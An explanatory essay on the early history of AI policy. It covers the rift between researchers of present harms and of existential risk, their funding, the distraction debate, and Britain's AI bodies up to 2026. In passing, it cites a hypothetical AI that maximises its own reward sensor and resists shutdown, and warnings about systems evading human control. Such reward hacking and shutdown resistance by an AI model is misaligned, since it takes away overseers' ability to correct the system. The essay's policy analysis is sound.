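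The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own, and the panel did not expect anyone to do so soon. Because each application took years of specialised work, it expected advances to arrive gradually and people to have time to adapt. These were reasons not to worry much before 2030. But the panel also wrote that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible, and a study of city life over 14 years could not support such a broad claim.

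AI100's panel recommended that governments recruit more people who understand AI, remove obstacles to research on its fairness, security, privacy and social effects, and help pay for more of that research. The second recommendation is close to AI Now's request about auditing, and the panel had the same two laws in mind. Unlike AI Now, the panel did not want more or stricter regulation, and it thought regulating "AI" as a single thing would be a mistake because the risks differed so much between fields.

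AI100's *Guidelines for the Future* supported this view with a comparison of privacy law in the United States and four European countries. Spain and France had strict, detailed rules, and companies there concentrated on avoiding fines. The United States and Germany set vaguer goals but required openness and enforced the law, and companies there hired privacy staff and took responsibility for protecting privacy. This is better evidence for well-designed regulation than for light regulation, since the successful countries also enforced their laws in a meaningful way.

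In 2016, the panel noticed a weakness in regulation by sector that few others saw at the time. Engineers often build software from components that several suppliers wrote without a particular use in mind. The panel thought it impractical to hold every supplier to the standards for the most dangerous uses, but unwise to allow unregulated components in those uses. General-purpose models later raised the same problem on a much larger scale.

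Two other institutes worked in much the same way as AI Now. Data & Society, a New York research institute founded by the Microsoft researcher danah boyd, wrote a primer on algorithmic accountability for left-leaning members of Congress in 2018. In Britain, the Nuffield Foundation set up the Ada Lovelace Institute that year to study how data and AI affect people and society. In 2019 the institute surveyed the public about facial recognition and called on companies and police forces to pause its use voluntarily. Like AI Now's request about black boxes, this call concerned a particular technology already in use, but it did not depend on a minister or a new law.

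### Why the existential-risk groups advised against early regulation

People who feared the worst outcomes from AI asked for fewer legal restrictions than people who feared lesser harms. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, reviewed the comments the White House received on AI in 2016 and found that worries about discrimination and inequality led to the most restrictive proposals.

In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was making the subject a priority. He saw at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, and defined the term as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He worried about misuse and catastrophic accidents, but did not think the systems of the day posed these risks.

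Karnofsky believed that efforts to publicize the risks had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage, which he feared could lead to "premature and/or counterproductive regulation". He thought donors were especially good at supporting a young field steadily over many years. Even if the early research turned out not to matter, more people with technical skills would have thought about the problem by the time it became urgent.

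This was a reasonable position in 2016, when nobody could have written a useful technical standard for controlling a superintelligence. One of Karnofsky's examples was a system that sets its own reward sensor to the maximum and then avoids being shut down, a more dangerous version of the cleaning robot that switches off its own vision. Researchers could study that problem straight away, but a law written around it might have fitted later language models badly.

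The Future of Humanity Institute also put research first. Its main policy document, Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), set out questions for scholars about how AI might develop, how states and companies might compete over it, and what good governance would look like. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge was a partial exception, since its co-founder Huw Price asked for a permanent official body to watch the long term, though he proposed no rules for it to enforce.

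The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* concedes that worries about human-level AI are so abstract that it is hard to know how they should guide decisions today. A lawmaker who accepted the existential-risk groups' advice could fund research, hire experts and wait. General advice to wait does not specify what evidence should lead a legislature to act, whereas AI Now had named the systems and agencies it wanted ministers to deal with. The people who worried about extinction therefore contributed to the early documents' focus on near-term concerns, as did those who dismissed them.

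Karnofsky did want some policy work to start at once. He hoped institutions with policy expertise would plan how governments should respond to different scenarios, and suggested they might begin with nearer-term problems such as surveillance and drones.

### Who paid for the work

The two groups relied mostly on different donors. Open Philanthropy's survey *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which came before Karnofsky's article of the same title, put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute was therefore very large for the field. It paid for a grants programme, to which Open Philanthropy added money. Open Philanthropy then backed a new research centre led by Stuart Russell, which *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*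 describes as a foothold for research on the subject. In 2017 it announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Karnofsky noted that most organisations devoted to these risks had connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

Work on present harms had other funders. In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others created a $27 million fund for research on the ethics and governance of AI. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity with a long record in social policy, funded the Ada Lovelace Institute.

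The separation followed partly from how Open Philanthropy chose its causes. It looked for problems that were important, tractable and neglected. This rule steers a donor away from problems that others already fund, even if the donor agrees that they matter. Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy was less likely to focus on job losses and inequality, partly because they would probably develop gradually and were less extreme, and partly because they were "somewhat less neglected".

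The near-term and existential camps overlapped somewhat. Hoffman had also backed OpenAI when it launched in 2015. The Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which studied both present and future AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and his wife, Mary, endowed AI100, and he had earlier convened the 2008–09 panel on long-term futures.

### Proposals to end the split

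Seth Baum called the two groups "presentists" and "futurists". He argued that they shared a moral starting point, because the principle that all lives count equally leads some people to oppose racial bias and others to care about the enormous number of people who may live in the future. He thought the more important division was between "societalists", who develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who develop it because it is interesting. Presentists and futurists who cared about society could work together by persuading more AI researchers to care about social effects, doing technical research that would make any AI more beneficial, and supporting policies that would improve the effects of all AI.

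These activities are useful mainly where the two groups' interests already coincide. Baum expected that emphasising near-term AI would often make sense, since researchers and policymakers were more interested in it. This emphasis could help futurists when a near-term policy also reduces a long-term risk, but it does nothing about long-term risks with no near-term counterpart.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, put the case more bluntly: "This divide is a mistake." They wanted people to pay more attention to the connections between the two perspectives. Stephen Cave ran the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge, and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh ran the university's centre on existential risk. One such connection is that methods for seeing why a program rejected a loan application may later help researchers work out what a more capable system is trying to do.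 But knowing that two problems are connected does not settle how much a funder should spend on each, which was a large part of the dispute.

The University of Cambridge essay proposed concentrating on a "mid-term" of 5 to 15 years ahead. It based its argument on the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people can't easily predict a technology's effects before it is well developed, but by the time the effects are obvious it is often too late to change them. Research on near-term problems tends to react to scandals, and research on human-level AI has little evidence to work from. In the mid-term, researchers might be able to extrapolate from existing trends while there was still time to act. One of the essay's examples was the use of advanced language models to run fake online personas. The weakness of this approach is that, like the old labels, it depends on a forecast. If AI advances faster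 than expected, problems that researchers had classed as long-term will arrive during the mid-term.

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people support the same practical step without settling their different reasons for it. Stix and Maas thought this would suit AI policy because the underlying disagreements were unlikely to end soon and some of the shared problems were urgent. They also worried that policymakers would treat a divided community as a set of competing interest groups.

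The main objection is that each group's reasons for agreeing matter again as soon as someone has to apply the agreement. Suppose both groups support a law requiring independent tests of AI systems before release, but one wants tests for discrimination and the other wants tests for dangerous abilities. If the regulator can afford only half the tests, the agreement won't help it choose. This limits the proposal but isn't a reason to reject it, since a law with too few tests may still be better for both groups than no law.

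### The report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, is the best example from this period of the joint work these researchers wanted. Its 26 authors included people from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and OpenAI, as well as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank.

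"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) considered how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI that already existed or was likely to exist within about five years. It divided the threats into digital, physical and political security. AI could make existing attacks cheaper, for instance by writing convincing fraudulent emails to thousands of people. It could also make new attacks possible, such as imitating a person's voice, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace.

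The report's contributors could agree on this partly because it did not cover accidents, mass unemployment or the danger that competing developers would neglect safety. Someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could sign the report alongside someone who expected superintelligence to end the world, because both could worry about a forged video of a president. The report was in effect an incompletely theorized agreement, which Stix and Maas suggested three years later.

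"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) advised policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to consider how others might misuse their work. It also recommended exploring new norms for openness, including assessing the risks of some kinds of research before publishing it. This last idea has the clearest link to a later decision, OpenAI's choice in February 2019 to hold back the full version of GPT-2. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who were then at OpenAI, co-wrote both the report and the GPT-2 announcement. They brought the idea to OpenAI's decision, although the company might have been cautious anyway, since it had already written in its 2018 charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published.

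The report had less visible effect on legislation. In Britain, the Commons committee cited it in a footnote. The Lords committee made a similar recommendation about misuse two months after the report came out, but the similarity alone does not show that the peers took theirs from the report.

### How far apart are the two research communities?

By the mid-2020s the two groups had become academic fields that researchers usually call AI safety and AI ethics. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces their formal beginnings to the mid-2010s, when the first policy documents were appearing. Two recent studies have measured how much contact the two fields have, but they cover researchers rather than think tanks, and neither can show how wide the gap was in 2016.

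In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified each author by the keywords in that author's papers and mapped collaborations between the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the set. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category.

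That is strong evidence of separation, but some of Roytburg and Miller's other results are weaker than they sound. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields, which they took as a sign that contact depended on a few people. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore has little to do with the split and arises because a few people across the whole network write with many others. Roytburg and Miller also classified 51% of these authors as mixed because their papers contained keywords from both fields.

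Chains of co-authors are a better sign of distance. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, which is a real but not huge gap.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined the content of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences, laboratories and individual researchers, up to July 2025. They used a language model to score each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it dealt with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' ideas, then sorted the papers into four groups.

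| Group | What the papers do | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Neither discuss the other field's positions in any depth nor combine the two fields' ideas | About 95% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Connect the two fields' concerns without discussing the other field's positions in depth | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Discuss the other field's positions and combine ideas from both | 59 |
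| Radical confrontation | Discuss the other field's positions mainly to reject them | 32 |

Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Only about 1.5% of ethics papers were confrontational, though that was more than four times the share of safety papers. The two fields have quarreled much more in public than in their journals and conference proceedings.

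The 95% figure is hard to interpret because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores don't show whether researchers refused to discuss them or had no reason to. A paper on reducing errors in a medical scanner, for example, may ignore the debate because it is irrelevant to the topic. The scoring was also difficult. When the two researchers checked a sample, their initial agreement with the model was only moderate (0.48 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures don't measure independent agreement.

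Their most useful finding is which topics bring the fields together. About 31% of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning and 25% with teaching AI systems what people want, compared with about 10% of the disengaged papers for each topic. A bridging paper typically applies a technique from safety research to a question from ethics, such as whose values a system should follow. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making systems robust against errors and attacks, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Those problems affect a biased hiring tool as well as a system that might escape control, and the White House had treated them as common ground in 2016.

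## Does concern about existential risk draw attention from present harms?

Experiments suggest that reading about existential risk does not make people worry less about present harms. It is less clear whether concern about existential risk diverts governments and donors from those harms, because nobody knows what they would otherwise have done with their time and money. Critics have argued since at least 2016 that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources from present harms, a claim called the distraction argument. Others complain instead that a focus on present harms left catastrophic risk unattended.

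### How critics made the argument

Ryan Calo had written with Kate Crawford in 2016 about neglected present harms. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), a primer for policymakers, he warned that disproportionate attention to an "AI apocalypse" could distract them from more immediate harms and discourage investment in research on AI's social effects. He considered this opportunity cost the strongest argument against dwelling on the subject. He called the danger an "AI Policy Winter", a phrase he took from the information scientist Solon Barocas. Calo did not expect AI to threaten humanity in the foreseeable future, but he conceded that if there was any such risk, "some thought and debate is worthwhile".

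John Naughton and Toby Walsh both argued in written evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that popular depictions of AI focused attention on remote threats such as superintelligence and away from more immediate problems. The committee reported that witnesses who blamed Hollywood and the press for the public's fears also wanted people to hear more about AI's benefits, and feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. The distraction argument therefore appealed both to people who wanted stricter rules for AI and to people who wanted the public to trust it more.

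Part of the worry was that superintelligence makes a good story. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had written "wonderful stories" that were easy to talk about, but that this did not make the scenarios in them the greatest risk.

The argument became much more prominent in 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed it. The journal *Nature* replied in June with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, called the warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI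 companies.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave the most detailed explanation of how distraction might happen. They argued that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, that funders have to choose priorities, and that people copy one another in what they pay attention to. They compared extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but gets little money because it is so unlikely. Like Calo, they thought some research on existential risk from AI was worthwhile.

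Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) repeated the argument for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They wrote that AGI received "outsized attention" while highly capable existing models already needed governing. They blamed calculations like Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, which make almost anything done for people alive now look unimportant by comparison.

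These critics claim that the public has limited attention, that lawmakers have limited time and money, and that companies use distant risks to avoid present rules. Any of these three claims could be true without the others.

### Public attention

The best evidence on the public comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

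Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups in their experiment would see different content in the same tone. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

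The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of present harms | Effect of existential-risk headlines when first tested | Effect in the third study |
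|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The increase of 0.18 was the only statistically significant result after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The decrease of 0.42 is the only result that favours the critics, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and disappeared in the larger third study. Participants also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

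*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about the experiments, argues that one worry about AI usually reinforces others. The results only weakly support this, because the increase found in the first study was much less certain in the third.

The experiments tested five headlines, so they can't show what months of news coverage would do. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the findings are evidence against the idea that concern about existential risk distracts individuals from present harms, but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and institutional agendas.

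Existential risk has not dominated the news either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) classified the AI harms reported by news media around the world, and put about 3.5% in the existential category and 31% in the societal one. These overall shares don't show whether stories about extinction displaced others after 2023. Experts' worries are also spread widely. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 risk areas that worried them most for the years up to 2030. The top choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power and disinformation.

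### Lawmakers' time and money

Richards and colleagues are right that legislatures have limited time, but time spent on existential risk need not come from time for biased algorithms. It could come from an unrelated subject, or a worried legislature could spend more time on AI as a whole.

American policymakers continued to address present harms in 2023. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, privacy, deepfakes and election interference, although introducing a bill takes far less time than passing one. In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks from the largest models.

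In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined each premise of the distraction argument and concluded from evidence like this that the argument was "largely unsupported". One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Their examples show that present harms still received attention, but not how much they would have received without the discussion of extinction.

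Britain provides the best evidence for the critics. In September 2023, while preparing an international summit that dealt mainly with extreme risks, the government disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which ministers had set up after the Commons committee called for an oversight body. It had also disbanded its AI Council. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, told a House of Lords committee that she could not say whether Britain had a functioning AI strategy, according to Computer Weekly's *Experts call for government to look beyond AI safety*.

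In February 2024, peers on the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee said the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that they also thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although they did not rule out a catastrophe.

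The timing fits the distraction argument, but it does not show that concern about extinction caused the closures. The government replaced the advisory board with a pool of outside experts, so it may have wanted to take advice differently. Governments' interest in extreme risk also faded quickly. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* notes that policymakers had moved away from the subject by the Paris summit of 2025, and welcomes the shift because resources are limited.

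Loi and colleagues report that in 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had made AI risk a priority, placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI policy. This connection shows that the donor had access to an influential office, but not that senators neglected present harms as a result.

Reported donations are larger for work on existential risk than for work on present harms. The Future of Life Institute has received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), and Loi and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety research at $336 million. In November 2023, ten American foundations together promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

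A large funding gap does not prove that one cause took money from the other. Open Philanthropy looks for problems that others neglect, so without AI risk it might have spent the money on something unrelated to AI. Some critics' groups also received more funding. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year.

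*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026), which compares work on robot rights with work on algorithmic bias, has a similar problem. It found similar numbers of publications on each but large differences in funding and policy influence, and it acknowledges that these findings do not show one subject displacing the other.

### Companies and regulation

Loi and colleagues argue that existential risk suits AI companies because it does not threaten their profits. Either AI stays under control and the profits continue, or humanity dies out and profits no longer matter. Calo wrote in a later article that treating AI as an existential threat gives its developers more prestige and points lawmakers towards lenient rules that those developers would welcome.

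Loi and colleagues' argument leaves out what governments might do to prevent extinction. A law that makes a company test a model for dangerous abilities, or delay its release, costs the company money straight away. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a bill of this kind, and when Newsom vetoed it he cited the burden on California's AI companies. The companies' opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that they welcome a focus on catastrophe. Some of them may still like discussing distant risks as long as nobody turns the discussion into law.

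Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening lawmakers would be a risky way to avoid regulation, and that industries such as tobacco have usually played down the dangers of their products. Their evidence on AI companies' behaviour is thinner. They mention that the head of Google called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This shows how a company reacts to a public embarrassment, but it is weak evidence of what its lobbyists ask for in private.

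People in the industry have also made the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in 2023 that speculation about the future should not crowd out more immediate challenges. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the attention to doomsday scenarios. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of Richards's co-authors, is a vice president at Google. They may well be right, but companies have a reason to call extinction a distraction if they want to avoid rules on their most capable models, and to talk about extinction if they want to avoid rules on bias.

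### The opposite complaint

*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, objects that critics want to dismiss existential risk or treat it as a problem for the distant future. Early policy documents give this complaint some support. The Commons committee, for example, dropped the explicit long-term remit that Huw Price had wanted for a new oversight body.

More recent evidence comes from *Regulating AI* (2026), which compared reports by AI committees in American states with research papers on how people interact with computers. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers. The danger that AI might pursue goals that conflict with human ones appeared in none of the reports but in 48% of the papers. Congress had also paid this danger little attention in its own early work on AI, though state politicians may reasonably have thought it was a job for Congress.

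In January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), one speaker approved of regulating narrow AI by sector but wanted the government to consult on rules for general AI, because developers still submitted their models for safety testing only voluntarily. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Lord Clement-Jones, whose committee had called the real risks "far more mundane" in 2018, as "increasingly alarmed" about the direction of AI, particularly in defence.

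This complaint has the same weakness as the distraction argument. There is little sign that committees would have spent more time on extinction if they had spent less on bias or jobs. The early documents did neglect existential risk, but usually because it seemed remote.

### Separating a risk from its politics

In 2023 the researchers Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher proposed separating the question of how serious a risk is from the question of what political effects come from talking about it. They suggested answering the first question with the methods companies already use to manage risk. An assessor estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, then decides whether to tolerate the risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it.

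In their illustration, discrimination by AI is very likely but has a smaller overall impact than extinction, while runaway AI is unlikely but its impact would be enormous. A government could work on both in proportion, just as a chemical company can prevent spills this year while planning for a future when it must change its whole business. The government could also accept that AI might cause extinction but decide to tolerate the risk for now.

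Their proposal is useful because much of the dispute about distraction is about the size of the risk. Calo thought extinction was not realistic in the foreseeable future, so almost any large effort to prevent it looked like a waste to him. Someone who put the chance at 10% would think the same effort too small. Counting headlines or grants could not resolve that disagreement.

Sætra and Danaher recognised that existential risks are very hard to estimate, and that some critics would reject any attempt to do so because choosing which risks to measure is itself political. Those critics have a point, since an official who includes extinction among the risks to measure has already given it some legitimacy. But excluding it is also a political decision, and a government that does so without an assessment cannot know whether it was right.

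## Which institutions did Britain and the United States build later?

Britain and the United States came to handle present harms and the dangers of frontier models through largely separate institutions. Existing regulators and civil rights law dealt with present harms. In November 2023 each government announced an institute to test the most capable models, but neither institute could require a company to hand over a model. Britain's early documents had a traceable effect on its choice to rely on existing regulators. The testing institutes resulted much more from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 than from early documents.

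### Britain's first two AI bodies

In his November 2017 budget, Philip Hammond, then chancellor, announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which would advise ministers on the safe and ethical use of data and AI. Its first two reviews were about how online platforms target people, and about bias in the algorithms used for recruitment, lending, policing and local government. Both were near-term concerns, and the centre could only advise on them. Ministers said they would eventually give it a basis in law, but they never did.

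The AI Council had a more commercial purpose. Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti recommended it in an October 2017 review of how to expand Britain's AI industry, and the government agreed in its AI Sector Deal of April 2018. The council's members, mostly from business and universities, advised on skills, data and AI adoption.

Neither body had the job of watching the long-term development of AI, which Huw Price had proposed in 2016. Lord Clement-Jones made a related complaint in January 2026, when he told the Lords that eight years earlier his committee had recommended following Mary Warnock's approach to IVF, but "sadly it has not been followed", according to Parallel Parliament.

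### Long-term risk in 2021

In January 2021 the AI Council called for a national AI strategy, and ministers published one that September. They wrote that the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals conflict with people's. They also promised to work with national security officials and researchers on catastrophic risks. ChatGPT came out 14 months later, so it couldn't have prompted the statement about AGI. That statement committed ministers to very little and came with no new body or budget.

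A House of Lords committee, whose members included Lord Rees and Lord Clement-Jones, was meanwhile examining how the country prepared for extreme risks. At a hearing of the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning (2021) on 13 January, Simon Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk criticised the government's classified assessment of security risks. He said it covered only the immediate future, treated every risk as an event, and gave a lot of attention to attacks but very little to dangers that build up within a system. He argued that technological risks needed action now, even though they would not reach their full extent for years.

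Stephen Cave objected instead to the way the assessment listed cyberattacks and disinformation as separate dangers, alongside floods. He thought this was the wrong way to treat AI, a general technology like steam. A committee on steam engines 200 years ago might have made rules to stop them exploding but missed the industrialisation of warfare. He suggested starting with bad outcomes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and asking how AI might make each one more likely.

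In its December 2021 report, the committee asked for a government chief risk officer and longer-term assessments. In August 2023 the government's public risk register listed AI as a chronic risk, a category for lasting problems rather than single events. Beard and Cave had wanted something like this, but by then ministers had many other reasons to add AI.

### The white paper and the taskforce

In March 2023 ministers published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, that proposed no new regulator and no new law. Existing regulators would apply five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. A central team would look for risks that the regulators might miss, including unlikely but severe ones such as existential risk from AGI. But if the team warned of such a risk, no regulator could have blocked a model's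 release in response. By February 2026 at least 13 British regulators had remits relating to AI, but none was dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

Within a month of the white paper, the government was treating the most capable models differently. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the team that had bought Covid vaccines. The taskforce was partly industrial policy at first, meant to build up Britain's own abilities in the technology as well as make it safe. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chose Ian Hogarth to chair it. Hogarth, an investor, had recently argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to "God-like AI". By September the taskforce had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and was mainly a safety research team.

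Its budget was about eleven times the £9 million that ministers had given the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in priorities, because testing large models requires expensive computers and scarce staff, and existing regulators were already spending money on present harms.

### The Bletchley summit

Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Officials limited it to highly capable general-purpose models. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, they argued that existing forums such as the G7 and the OECD either concentrated on other aspects of AI or included only advanced economies. Nine of the countries at the summit, including China, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, belonged to none of the main forums.

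Delegates discussed misuse, unexpected abilities, loss of control and the effects of AI on society, including bias and job losses, so the organisers had included some present harms. Delegates concluded that existing systems were "relatively easily controlled" and did not pose an existential risk. But 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

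On the first day of the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked in a speech at the American embassy in London whether it was not existential for an older man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. Most of the civil society groups that had come to London were not invited to the summit and met at the British Library instead. The British government had a reasonable case for holding a summit on frontier models, since other forums had neglected them, but it could have done so without excluding these groups. CSIS thought policymakers were underestimating how sceptical the groups had become.

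### The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

At the summit Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the jobs of testing advanced AI, researching safety and sharing information. It could study misuse, loss of control and harm to society, so it could check a frontier model for bias, but it could do nothing about an ordinary company's biased hiring program. Ministers said it was not a regulator.

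In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its staff continued to study loss of control over AI. The change separated near-term and existential concerns more sharply than in 2023, this time by dropping bias, a present harm, from the institute's focus.

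Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Its main weakness, they write, is that it has no legal right to see a model and so depends on the goodwill of the companies. In September 2026 the White House asked those companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days.

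Labour had promised a law in the July 2024 King's Speech, saying it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, it had not introduced a bill (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). In October 2025, a witness told a parliamentary committee that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and feared it would be too narrow to deal with existing systems such as ChatGPT. Campaigners on present harms were now complaining of neglect, as Price had in 2016.

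### British inquiries after ChatGPT

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed twelve challenges for AI governance in an interim report in August 2023. Bias came first and existential risk last, but the committee treated extinction as a question for government, which its predecessor had not done in 2016. In its final report, in May 2024, it urged the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' existing powers proved inadequate. It also worried that the AI Safety Institute had not been able to test some companies' models before release.

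Unlike the peers of 2018, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee estimated the likelihood of catastrophic and existential risks in its February 2024 report on large language models. The estimates are rough, but readers can check them later. The committee thought it almost certain that no existential risk would materialise within three years, and highly likely that none would within ten. It considered a catastrophe with thousands of deaths unlikely within three years.

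Two years later, the subject had become much more respectable in Parliament. On 8 January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax asked ministers how they would keep advanced AI controllable, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). He asked because the head of MI5, the domestic security service, had warned about autonomous systems that might evade human control.

The change is clearest in the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes both MPs and peers. It opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether existing law protected people's rights. At a hearing that December, recorded in the committee's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), the Conservative MP Desmond Swayne asked two academics to rate their worry about superintelligence from one to ten. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody should build it, replied, "Eleven." He wanted companies to keep to narrow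 systems and suggested that officials could distinguish these from general systems by their training data, because a general system needs data of every kind, while a system for biology may need only DNA.

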